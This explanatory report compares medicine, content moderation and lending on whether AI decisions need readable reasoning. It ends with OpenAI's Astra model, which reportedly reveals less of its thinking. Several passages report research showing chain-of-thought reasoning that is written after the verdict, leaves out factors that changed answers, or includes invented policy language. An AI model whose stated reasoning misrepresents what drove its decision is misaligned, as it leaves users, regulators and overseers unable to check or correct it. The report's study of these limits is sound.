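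The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules on software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. But if the same software predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, it is a regulated device. Faruq and Deoras (2026) give the fourth criterion as the reason in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a set of slides from an FDA webinar. The agency likewise separates advice about chronic back pain from advice about back pain after an injury. Sepsis and stroke alarms are also devices, as is software that indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient to a larger hospital. Viz.ai's software would fail the first criterion anyway, because it analyses scans.

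The FDA's 2022 guidance treated urgency as part of the third criterion, and the revised guidance moves it to the fourth. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says this leaves the overall approach unchanged and that the agency still hasn't defined when a decision becomes time-critical. The FDA bases its argument on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, which it expects to be worse under time pressure. Cooley, another law firm, objects in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) that doctors make urgent decisions all the time, and that the FDA supports its concern with a single aeronautics paper from 2004.

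Adding a chain of thought, however clear, doesn't exempt a sepsis alarm from device regulation. Under that regulation, the developer can rely on evidence that the alarm works, so a fast tool can be lawful without showing its reasoning. Viz.ai's stroke software, which gives no written reasoning, already had FDA clearance when the Houston trial began. The EU's AI Act also lists emergency triage among high-risk uses.

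For slower decisions, developers have a real incentive to keep the software's reasoning readable. The FDA recommends that they describe in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how well it did in clinical studies. It also recommends that the software show the relevant facts about the patient and flag any that are missing. In one of the agency's examples, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the agency's criteria partly because the doctor can't see which variables most influenced its advice.

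The FDA's guidance does not require a chain of thought. It warns against overloading the reader, so thousands of tokens of raw reasoning might make a product harder to review. A short summary would suit the guidance better, but a model could write that summary after reaching its recommendation. The agency wants professionals to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient, but has no test for whether an explanation matches what the software did.

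### What clinicians do with an explanation

The fourth criterion rests on the assumption that professionals who can see the basis for advice will notice when it is bad. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 *JAMA* study. They gave descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure to 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and asked whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some cases came with predictions from an accurate AI model, and others with predictions from a model deliberately biased, for example, to diagnose pneumonia in any patient aged 80 or over. Half the participants also got an explanation in the form of a chest X-ray with coloring over the areas that had influenced the model.

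Without AI, the participants' diagnoses were right 73% of the time. The predictions changed that by the following number of percentage points:

| AI predictions | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The bad advice did much more harm than the good advice helped, and the explanations made little difference. The biased model's coloring often marked areas unrelated to the diagnosis, which should have been a warning to participants, who were answering an online survey with no patient waiting. Those who saw the coloring did only about 2 points better than those who didn't, a difference that could easily be chance.

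Coloring part of an X-ray is a crude way to explain a diagnosis, and a sentence might work better. A doctor can reject "Pneumonia, because the patient is 83" much more easily than a patch of red over a rib. But fluent text can also persuade doctors even when it is wrong. In a small 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, doctors trained in using AI could consult written advice from a ChatGPT model. Those whose advice included deliberate errors in half the cases scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those whose advice was sound.

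Over-reliance can also make clinicians miss things. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* (2024), radiologists read 758 mammograms with and without AI. Half the women had cancer, far more than in ordinary screening, for which the researchers had set the AI's threshold. With AI, the radiologists found 16 cancers they had missed without it, but missed 39 they had found without it. They also raised far fewer false alarms, correctly clearing 86% of healthy women, up from 67%. The radiologists seem to have moved towards the AI's threshold.

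AI advice can help doctors when they have time to weigh it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study, doctors included the right diagnosis in 75% of simulated consultations with live AI help and 65% without it. The study compared AI help with no help, so it doesn't show whether doctors benefited from the AI's reasons or only from its suggestions.

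### Trials in place of reasons

If clinicians make such poor use of explanations, a hospital could skip them and measure whether patients do better with the software. Doctors already accept this kind of evidence for drugs, and they prescribed some effective ones for decades before anyone knew how they worked.

The best example in AI is a Swedish trial of breast screening with about 106,000 women. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how, in the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and sent most to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. The radiologists could also see the software's findings. The software is an image-recognition network with no chain of thought.

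*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cites an early analysis of 80,033 women in which screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. False alarms affected 1.5% of women in both groups, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI. In the full results, which Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI. That difference could be chance, but it suggests that the software wasn't missing dangerous tumours. No written explanation could have shown these results, because they depend on what the software and the radiologists do together.

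Such a trial is harder to run in emergency care. Women joined the Swedish trial in 2021 and 2022, and its full results weren't available until 2026. A developer may replace a language model several times in that period, and results for one version might not hold for the next. The Houston trial included every eligible patient at four hospitals for over a year and was still too small to measure disability reliably. Results may also not carry over to other patients, as the radiologists' behaviour in the experiment with many cancer cases suggests.

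A trial also measures averages. The software could improve care overall while moving patients with a stigmatising label down the queue, and researchers would count it as a success unless they looked at those patients separately. Readable reasoning could help with individual cases like these, though it may be more useful to a hospital safety team than to the nurse at the desk. A team investigating why a patient collapsed in the waiting room has days to read a few thousand tokens. For that purpose, the hospital needs to store the chain of thought but doesn't need to show it to anyone during the shift.

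The FDA is considering a testing-based approach to medical devices that use generative AI, including language models. Its discussion paper, announced on 18 August 2026, proposes assessing a device's competence with benchmarks and then confirming the results in clinical use (AuntMinnie, *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*). Patients, clinicians and companies had sent in hundreds of comments by early November (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). If the agency adopts the proposal, a developer could get a fast language model approved by showing that it performs well, even if no one can read its reasoning.

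## Live content moderation, where volume costs as much as delay

Content moderation means finding posts, messages and broadcasts that break the law or a platform's rules, then removing or hiding them or suspending the accounts behind them. Software has to check every item to find the few bad ones, and the largest platforms receive hundreds of millions of new items a day, so a fraction of a cent per item can matter as much as a fraction of a second. *CoPE* (2025), a paper on a small moderation model, describes the resulting trade-off between running the software very quickly, which reduces accuracy, and running it after a post is public, which prevents less harm.

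### How long each kind of content can wait

Players in an online game expect a text message to appear almost at once, so a filter has well under half a second to check it. Spoken abuse is harder to block because other players hear the words immediately. In the Call of Duty games, ToxMod software monitors voice chat and reports likely abuse, and the publisher, Activision, decides later whether to punish the player. That leaves plenty of time for written reasoning, but the other players have already heard the insult.

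A harmful livestream does more damage the longer it runs. In 2019 a gunman broadcast his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand, on Facebook for 17 minutes. Fewer than 200 people watched live, and the first user report arrived 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Facebook removed or blocked about 1.5 million copies within a day. A model that took ten seconds to reason could have cut off nearly all of the broadcast if anything had flagged it.

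A platform can check a post before or after publishing it. People will wait a few seconds for a video, which takes time to process anyway, but they are less willing to wait for a comment.

Chatbot moderation has the tightest deadline, because people read the answer while the model is still writing it. A second model, called a guard, has to stop a harmful answer partway through. At 100 tokens per second, a 20-token sentence takes 200 milliseconds to write. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) presents a guard that writes arguments for and against a text being safe before it decides. That guard took 664 milliseconds per prompt on an H100 chip, while a guard without reasoning took 67. Only the guard without reasoning could check each sentence before the chatbot finished the next.

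A developer could still use the slower guard by showing the answer two-thirds of a second late and running several checks at once. The amount of text the guard generates would be a bigger problem than the delay. If it wrote 300 tokens of reasoning about each sentence, it would write 3,000 tokens to check a ten-sentence answer of 200 tokens, 15 times the answer's length. Shorter reasoning would help. The same paper cites an earlier test in which unrestricted reasoning added 171% to a guard's response time and a single sentence of reasoning added 35%.

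### A cheap filter and an expensive judge

Platforms usually save money by moderating in layers. A small, fast model checks everything, and a larger model or a person looks only at what it flags. In *Filter-And-Refine* (2025), Wang, Shi and colleagues describe how TikTok does this for video:

1. A small model converts each new video into a list of numbers and compares it with a bank of known high-risk videos. It drops the 97.5% of traffic that looks least like them.
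2. A language model that can also process images, built on a 7-billion-parameter model, examines the rest. It answers yes or no in a single token, and the probability of each answer gives a score.

This cost 1.5% as much as running the larger model on every video. In live tests on 12 kinds of violation, automatic actions rose by 41%, and a larger share of them were correct.

TikTok's larger model could write out its reasons, but TikTok trained it to answer with one word. Like the robot model TacitVLA, it learned partly from written descriptions, including captions that pointed out what might be wrong with a video, but it doesn't write any when it decides. So neither the larger model nor the filter produces readable reasoning, though an engineer could inspect the filter's decision by looking up which known video the new one resembled.

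According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company uses small classifiers to pick out content on subjects such as biology and self-harm, which a reasoning model called Safety Reasoner then reviews. Sometimes the review runs in the background so that users don't have to wait. In some launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power. For images and Sora 2 videos, which take longer to generate than text, Safety Reasoner checks the output step by step and can block it in real time.

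Both systems depend on the filter, because a harmful item that it clears never reaches the second layer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

### A reasoning moderator and a streaming classifier

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a public version of this approach. A developer gives it a written policy and an item to judge, and the model writes a chain of thought before its verdict. A gaming forum could write a rule about posts that discuss cheating and change it the next day without retraining the model. The developer can also read the reasoning to see how the model interpreted the rule.

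Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-Stream checks a chatbot's answer token by token, without writing any reasoning. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), small extra layers convert the guard's internal state into probabilities that the text so far is safe, controversial or unsafe. To avoid false alarms, the guard flags an answer only after two bad tokens in a row. It learns its policy in training, but an operator can choose whether to treat controversial text as safe or unsafe.

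| | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Qwen3Guard-Stream, 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on OpenAI's 2022 moderation test | 82.9% | 81.2% |
| Score on ToxicChat | 79.9% | 81.7% |
| Parameters used per token | 3.6 billion | 4 billion |
| Text written before a verdict | Chain of thought | None |
| Changing the policy | Edit the text | Retrain, or switch between two settings |

The scores combine how many harmful items a model catches with how often its flags are correct. OpenAI and the Qwen Team ran their tests separately, and OpenAI used its own policies. The Qwen scores are for the more permissive setting and fall to 70.0% and 73.0% in the stricter one. With those caveats, the two models are about equally accurate. They also need similar computing power per token, so gpt-oss-safeguard takes more computing power overall mainly because it has to read a policy and write its reasoning.

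In nearly 86% of 813 test answers, Qwen3Guard-Stream raised its first flag in the sentence that human labellers had marked as the first bad one. It did worse on the looser language of reasoning models' chains of thought, where it caught the problem within 128 tokens about 67% of the time. *Kelp* (2025) describes a rival streaming guard that beat Qwen3Guard-Stream on most of the datasets its developers tested. Both models are more than a year old.

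The written reasoning can also mislead. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that it may include invented content, such as language that doesn't match the developer's policy. A developer who noticed this would learn that something had gone wrong, but a user given the text as an explanation might think the invented rule was real.

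### What the reasoning adds

These two models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of reasoning. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained the same small language model twice on the same 127,465 examples, once to write reasoning before its verdict and once to give only the verdict. The average scores were 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. An even smaller classifier, which reads the whole text at once, scored 82.90 with about a hundredth of a reasoning guard's computing power.

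The gap was wider when Na let the guards flag only 1% of harmless items. The small classifier then caught 44.8% of harmful items, while a published reasoning guard caught 10.1%. Platforms care about this limit because flagging 1% of a billion harmless posts means 10 million wrong flags.

Na argues that reasoning guards mostly reach a verdict before writing the reasoning that justifies it. When Na had a guard write its reasoning again, the verdict changed only 5% of the time. This alone is weak evidence, since a guard that reasoned well would also keep reaching the same verdict. Na's better evidence is that the verdict was detectable in the guard's internal state near the start of its reasoning, with about the same confidence as at the end.

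These tests mostly involve short judgements about whether a text is harmful, and Na acknowledges that they may be too easy for reasoning to help. Reasoning could matter more for rules with several steps or exceptions. In a second paper, *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), Na compared a wordless guard with a reasoning guard on text and images. The wordless guard was slightly better at judging chatbots' answers (77.3 against 76.6) and about 150 times faster. The reasoning guard was better at judging users' requests (78.7 against 75.9), mostly because of its results on images. A platform would therefore lose little accuracy by leaving out the reasoning in most simple cases.

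### The price of a billion items

Suppose a platform checks a billion items a day, and a reasoning model writes 300 tokens about each at an assumed price of $0.40 per million tokens:

1,000,000,000 × 300 ÷ 1,000,000 × $0.40 = $120,000 a day

That is about $44 million a year. Prices vary widely with the model and the company that runs it, and a platform can cut the bill by sending only 1% of items to the reasoning model:

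| Price per million tokens | Every item, per day | 1% of items, per day |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $30,000 | $300 |
| $0.40 | $120,000 | $1,200 |
| $2.00 | $600,000 | $6,000 |
| $24.00 | $7,200,000 | $72,000 |

The highest price is GPT-Realtime-2's launch price for text, and the others are illustrative. None of the totals include the cost of reading. Reading a 1,000-token policy for each of the billion items would add $100,000 a day at $0.10 per million tokens, though providers often charge less for repeated text. Reasoning about every item would also take enough hardware to run about 3,500 copies of a model at once, each writing 1,000 tokens per second without a break.

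The largest companies could afford this at the lower prices. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, summarising the Financial Times, reports that Meta expects to save billions of dollars a year by moving moderation to language models, although Meta disputes that cost is the reason. But moderation brings in no direct revenue, as *CoPE* points out, and platforms earn very little from each item. A manager who can get the same accuracy from a classifier that doesn't write out its reasoning has little reason to spend an extra $44 million.

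Layering makes the reasoning cheap, but it produces none for the 99% of items that the filter clears. A platform could check for missed harm by sending a random one in a thousand of those items to the reasoning model. At $0.40 per million tokens, this would cost about $120 a day.

### Meta and TikTok replace reviewers

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has moved quickly from human reviewers to language models this year. In March, it announced that it would rely less on outside moderation companies and reported that in early tests its new systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes (Meta, 2026). By June, AI was doing half of Meta's content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). The Decoder reports that the company plans for AI to do more than 90% of the review for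 some kinds of content by the end of the year.

TikTok is making similar cuts. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) describes layoffs of hundreds of workers in Ireland and Spain as platforms turn to AI. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reported in November that dismissed TikTok moderators were fighting back.

Meta now claims that its models make 13% fewer mistakes than people when acting against content, and find 10% more real violations. Its statement doesn't give the underlying error rate or the share of appeals that users win, so outsiders can't work out how many people Meta wrongly penalises.

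Employees give a worse account. In *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026), Harrison Dupré summarises a Guardian investigation in which staff said that the systems miss nuance, especially outside English, that some moderation teams are half their former size, and that users now have more trouble getting mistakes fixed. These individual accounts don't contradict Meta's averages, since a system can make fewer mistakes overall but more in some languages.

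Meta trained the models partly on human reviewers' decisions in appeals, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. As Meta employs fewer reviewers, it will have fewer new human decisions to train or test the models on. In March it promised that people would keep a key role in appeals over disabled accounts. But in July, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that users who lost accounts by mistake could often appeal only to AI.

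### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied in full since February 2024. Article 17 requires a platform that restricts someone's content or account to send them a statement of reasons. The statement has to give:

- what the platform did, such as removing the post or making it less visible
- the facts it relied on
- whether software detected the content or made the decision
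- the law or platform rule involved, and why the content breaks it
- how to appeal

The statement must be "clear and easily comprehensible and as precise and specific as reasonably possible". The law doesn't require a chain of thought, so a platform can use a classifier that produces no text and attach a standard sentence for each kind of violation. A platform that stored its model's reasoning could reasonably be more specific, so it might have to give more detail under the same wording.

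Article 24(5) requires online platforms, except small ones, to send these statements to a public database. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) reviews research on this database. More than 99.8% of statements cite the platform's own terms rather than a law. Nearly half of the platforms in one study gave no meaningful information beyond the required category, and free-text explanations are often formulaic and machine-generated. When other researchers matched 100 TikTok statements to the rules they cited, both the statements and the rules were often so broad that they could cover almost anything.

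The form itself causes some of this vagueness. Each statement must fit one of 17 categories, including one for other violations of the platform's terms. Any broken rule violates those terms, and the category also covers nudity and age restrictions, which overlap with more specific categories. Ranucci and colleagues recommend different forms for different kinds of service, with more required fields.

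The statements reveal even less about how a platform reached its decision, though a template can tell a user which rule the platform applied. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), an audit of the database, describes the entries on automation as choices from a short fixed list, so they can't show what a model detected or how it weighed it. Even those entries can be wrong. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) cites research finding that Facebook and Instagram reported extensive fully automated moderation in their own transparency reports but none in the database. The database also leaves out the moderated content to protect privacy, so researchers can't check whether a reason fits the post.

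The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) relies on people to correct mistakes. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to a platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the process, and the platform must not decide complaints "solely on the basis of automated means", so it can't let users appeal only to an AI. Users can also take a dispute to an independent body, though its decision isn't binding. Small companies are exempt from the appeal rules.

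### The rule or the cause

Someone whose post is removed mainly wants it back, and may only need to know which rule it broke and which words broke it. If the platform identifies the sentence it treated as a threat, the user can reply that it is a line from a film. A reviewer can then judge the post afresh without knowing why the software got it wrong. Similarly, a judge's written reasons have to justify the ruling, but no one checks whether they match the judge's private thoughts. Publishing the detailed causes of removals would also help spammers avoid the filter. Na suggests producing an explanation only when someone asks for one, which would take far less computation than reasoning about every item.

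But citing the rule a post broke can hide why the classifier removed it. Suppose a classifier removes posts as hate speech because they contain a word that members of a minority use about themselves. Every affected user gets the same notice citing the hate speech rule. Some appeal and win, but the classifier keeps removing similar posts because no one has found out that the word triggers the removals. If a reasoning model wrote that it had treated the word as a slur, a reviewer could spot the mistake and fix it for everyone.

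This mostly helps people who can compare many cases, such as the platform's own staff, regulators and researchers. They could also find the problem by rerunning posts with the word changed, as the Texas researchers did with patients' records. For a single user, a specific rule, the relevant passage and a human reviewer are probably more useful than a chain of thought. A platform could still keep the reasoning for investigators by having a reasoning model decide the 1% of items that its filter flags. This would give it a readable record of each restriction and cost about $1,200 a day at $0.40 per million tokens.

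## Card payments and credit, where one bank decision needs reasons and another does not

A US bank that suspects fraud refuses a card payment in a fraction of a second, and usually doesn't have to tell the customer why. It has weeks to respond to a loan application, and must be able to give specific reasons if it refuses. Banks can use similar models for both decisions, so comparing the two helps show how a legal duty to explain affects the models they use.

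### Fraud screening in 50 milliseconds

When someone taps a card, the payment request travels over a network such as Visa or Mastercard to the bank that issued the card. The network scores the payment for fraud risk on the way, and the bank uses that score, often alongside its own, to decide whether to approve the payment.

In February 2024, Mastercard announced Decision Intelligence Pro, a new version of its scoring system, which it said improves a payment's score in less than 50 milliseconds. Mastercard was then handling about 125 billion transactions a year. The model is a neural network that estimates how likely a cardholder is to spend money at a particular shop, based on the shops they have visited before. It outputs only a number, with no written explanation.

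At 100 tokens per second, a language model could write 5 tokens in 50 milliseconds, or 50 tokens at 1,000 per second, if nothing else took any time. Money is less of an obstacle than time, because 300 tokens of reasoning about every payment would cost about $15 million a year at $0.40 per million tokens, and Mastercard's annual revenue is in the tens of billions. Shoppers already wait a second or two at the till, so the network could probably also add 300 milliseconds if it had a good reason to.

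When a bank declines a card payment, nobody is waiting to read the reasoning. The shop receives a short code such as "do not honor", and the cardholder may get a text message asking whether they made the payment. Replying "yes" usually solves the problem faster than reading an explanation would. Detailed reasons would also help thieves learn what to avoid.

Newer systems don't use words either. Several companies have built transaction foundation models, which learn from long sequences of payments much as a language model learns from text. A bank can then adapt them to different tasks. Visa Research's *TransactionGPT* (2025) describes one that detected anomalous payments better than a competitive production model. It was also more accurate than language models Visa fine-tuned for the comparison, and faster to train and run. A card network therefore has little reason to switch to a model that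 could explain its decisions in writing.

*CADENCE* (2026), a paper on forecasting businesses' cash flow, describes two more models. Visa's TREASURE learned from six billion card transactions to predict details of a cardholder's next payment, such as the amount and the merchant. PRAGMA learned from 24 billion banking events involving 26 million people by filling in hidden parts of their records. Its developers adapted it to both fraud detection and credit scoring, so a bank could use the same underlying network for credit decisions, which need reasons, and fraud decisions, which don't.

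### Where the law draws the line

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in US lending, and Regulation B sets out the details. A lender that refuses an application, or takes some other "adverse action", must give the applicant its main reasons or notice of their right to ask for those reasons. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* puts the limit for refusing an application at 30 days after the applicant has supplied missing information, compared with Mastercard's 50 milliseconds.

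Refusing a card payment at the till generally isn't adverse action, the type of decision for which a bank may have to give reasons. It can be if the refusal denies a formal application for more credit, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official comments on the regulation. The regulation itself adds refusals that close the account or worsen its terms. So a bank that blocks one suspicious credit card payment owes no reasons, but it may owe them if it then closes the account, even if the same fraud score led to both decisions.

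European law also distinguishes between the two decisions, though less sharply. The EU's 2015 payment services directive requires a provider that refuses a payment to give its reasons if possible, unless another law forbids it. The EU AI Act lists credit scoring as high-risk but exempts fraud detection.

Under Regulation B, a lender that refuses a loan can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. According to the CFPB's comments, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and listing more than four is unlikely to help. If none of the reasons on the bureau's sample form is the real one, the lender can't tick the closest. For instance, the CFPB's notes on the form say that a lender that looks only at references from banks has to write "insufficient bank references" instead of "insufficient credit references".

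The reasons must be accurate, but they can be very short. The lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the CFPB accepts "length of residence" as a reason. By contrast, the FDA's guidance on medical software recommends a fuller explanation but has no test for whether the explanation matches what the software did.

### Turning a score into reasons

Many lenders use a scorecard, which gives points for each factor and adds them up. Suppose an applicant needs 215 points and gets 180:

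| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 75 | 90 |
| Card balances | 40 | 65 | 60 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 40 | 55 |
| Income | 50 | 40 | 45 |
| Total | 180 | 220 | 250 |

The main reasons are the factors where the applicant fell furthest short. Compared with people who barely passed, those are card balances (25 points short) and payment history (15). Compared with all applicants, they are payment history (30) and length of credit history (25). Lenders may use either comparison under the official comments on Regulation B, so two lenders with identical scorecards could lawfully give the same person different reasons.

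Machine learning models are harder to explain because the effect of one factor can depend on another. Lenders can use an attribution method, which divides the gap between the applicant's score and a reference score among the factors. A popular one is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017. It draws on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among the players who produced it. The calculation switches the factors one at a time from the reference person's values to the applicant's, repeats this in every possible order, and averages each factor's effect on the score.

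Suppose the reference score is 700 and the pass mark is 650. The applicant has a missed payment, which costs 45 points. They also have high card balances and a short credit history, which cost 60 points together but nothing separately. Their score is 700 − 45 − 60 = 595. The second column below gives each factor's Shapley value, and the third gives the score if only that factor had been fine:

| Factor | Points lost (Shapley) | Score if fixed alone | Result |
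|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 45 | 640 | Refused |
| High card balances | 30 | 655 | Approved |
| Short credit history | 30 | 655 | Approved |

The Shapley values show the missed payment as the main reason for the low score, but the lender would have refused the loan even without it. Fixing either of the other two factors would have been enough to get it approved. Both calculations describe the model correctly, because Shapley values measure how much each factor contributed to the low score, while the other calculation finds a change that would have reversed the decision.

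Some versions of SHAP can attribute a score to a factor that the model doesn't use. If people with short credit histories tend to have low incomes, a version that accounts for this link may attribute part of a low score to income, although the model used only credit history. A lender that gave the applicant this reason would be citing a factor it had not "considered or scored".

These disagreements also occur in practice. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues found that popular explanation methods often gave different factors as the most important, and that data scientists mostly resolved the conflict with rules of thumb, such as trusting the method they liked best.

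### Which US guidance still stands

Two CFPB circulars once applied the duty explicitly to AI. The first barred lenders from using complex algorithms if that left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons (ABA Banking Journal, *CFPB to lenders*, 2022). The second, released in September 2023, dealt with lenders that relied on the sample form's checklist when AI had made the decision (CFPB, 2023). Covington objected in *CFPB circular on AI credit denials at odds with existing law* (2023) that the bureau had gone beyond the law and hadn't consulted the public.

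The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. But the NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre, points out that the withdrawals didn't change the statutes, the regulations or the official comments on them. The rules on accurate reasons and on the sample form are in those comments, so they still apply. Liput (2026), in the trade column *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that on 5 May 2026 the CFPB restated, in a Circular 2026-03, that a complicated model is no excuse for failing to give accurate reasons. However, this could be a slip for the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, which made the same point.

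The CFPB then amended Regulation B itself this year. Goodwin's *CFPB Finalizes Rule To Scale Back ECOA Protections* (2026) lists changes on disparate impact, special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups and deadlines for small business lending, but none to the duty to give reasons. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking policy harms a protected group more than others. If lenders face less liability for it, they have less reason to study their models' wider effects. Two non-profit groups sued over the changes on 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

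Bank supervisors have separate guidance on model risk, the danger of losing money because a model is wrong or a bank misuses it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies on 17 April, replaced guidance from 2011. It mainly advises banks with more than $30 billion in assets to check a model's design, compare its predictions with what happened and keep monitoring it. For models whose theory is hard to assess, it suggests measures of interpretability or a comparison with other models, so a bank could choose the comparison and not examine how the model works. The guidance isn't binding, and it states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although supervisors can still act against a bank for unsafe practices. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring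 models at the same time.

The April guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents. On 4 November the OCC issued a framework for its examiners that covers them, including their use in credit decisions and fraud detection. The framework calls AI "super intelligence", following a recent executive order. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may consider how explainable a system is when assessing its risk, and the bank's legal obligations stay the same. The framework isn't enforceable either, though banks usually follow such guidance closely (Schroeder, 2026, *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*).

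Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argues that this leaves banks to decide how AI affects fair lending. It wants independent audits of lending models and a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). Regulation B already nearly guarantees the explanation. The audits would add more, because applicants can't tell from the reasons they receive whether the lender used a sound method to find them.

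From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado must show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or account, and must let them correct mistakes, Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*.

### The Austrian phone contract

In the EU, the leading case began when a mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract costing about €10 a month. An automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk, and she asked how it reached that result. She relied on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions.

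The EU Court of Justice ruled on the case, C-203/22, on 27 February 2025. It held that the company must explain, concisely and understandably, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The Court suggested that a company might instead say how different personal data would have changed the result. A lender could tell the applicant with 595 points, for example, that lower card balances would have raised the score to 655.

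Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that the details were a trade secret. The Court held that a company can't withhold them on that ground alone. It must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much to disclose.

The ruling requires more than Regulation B does, because a bare phrase such as "length of residence" doesn't explain a procedure. But the person has to request the explanation, and the company can prepare it long after the decision. The ruling doesn't require the model to reason in words.

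### Whether the duty changed the models

The US duty to give reasons seems to have influenced how lenders build models. The credit bureau Equifax designed a neural network called NeuroDecision with built-in restrictions so that it could produce reasons for refusals. A typical restriction ensures that an extra missed payment can never raise someone's score. Without it, a lender could give a reason that made no sense to the applicant. The duty also discourages lenders from using data they would be embarrassed to name in a letter.

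The duty to give reasons hasn't forced lenders to use models that a person can follow. Upstart, a US online lender, uses machine learning with more than a thousand variables and still sends applicants reasons. Scorecards also suited lenders in other ways, such as satisfying bank supervisors, so the duty doesn't fully explain their long popularity. It has probably narrowed the choice of models somewhat and encouraged a large business in explanations that lenders add afterwards.

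Lenders may not lose much accuracy by using readable models. In 2018 the credit scoring company FICO released data on about 10,000 applications for home equity loans and challenged researchers to explain a model's predictions. Chen, Rudin and colleagues instead built a model that was readable from the start, described in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018). The model groups related factors into subscores and combines those into a risk estimate. It was about as accurate as neural networks and other unrestricted models.

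Alonso and Carbó (2021), in *Understanding the Performance of Machine Learning Models to Predict Credit Default*, found a larger benefit from using a less readable model. Using data from a major Spanish bank, they estimated that switching from a simple statistical model to XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, could cut the capital the bank must hold against losses by 12.4% to 17%. But their simple model was much more basic than Chen and colleagues' model, which can capture effects that a plain formula misses, so a well-designed readable model might recover part of the gain.

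If a language model decided on loans, its chain of thought would look like a list of reasons but could leave out some that mattered, which would be a new problem for lenders. Duzan and Cooper Stickland found that irrelevant details often changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. If an applicant's neighbourhood had changed the decision and the chain of thought mentioned only income, a lender that copied it into its letter would break the rule on accurate reasons. A lender with an action log and the same version of the model could check for this by changing the address and running the application again. It could therefore do without the chain of thought and still work out what to put in the letter.

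## OpenAI's Astra and the proposals for keeping general-purpose models readable

A bank that wants a language model to help with loan decisions will usually pay to use a general-purpose model from a company such as OpenAI rather than train its own, and a hospital or a moderation team will often do the same. The developer decides how much reasoning the model has to write down, and customers get the same design whether they have a month or half a second to make a decision.

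This is partly why a report about one model caused such alarm in September 2026. On September 1, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI's forthcoming model would reveal less of its thinking because of a technique that improved its performance. The technique, recurrent depth, runs some of a model's layers more than once before the model writes the next token.

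### The alarm and the reply

Recurrent depth appealed to OpenAI for commercial reasons. Hashim explains that it lets a developer get more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model, and Kahn (2026) reports in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* that many businesses were already complaining about the cost of the best models.

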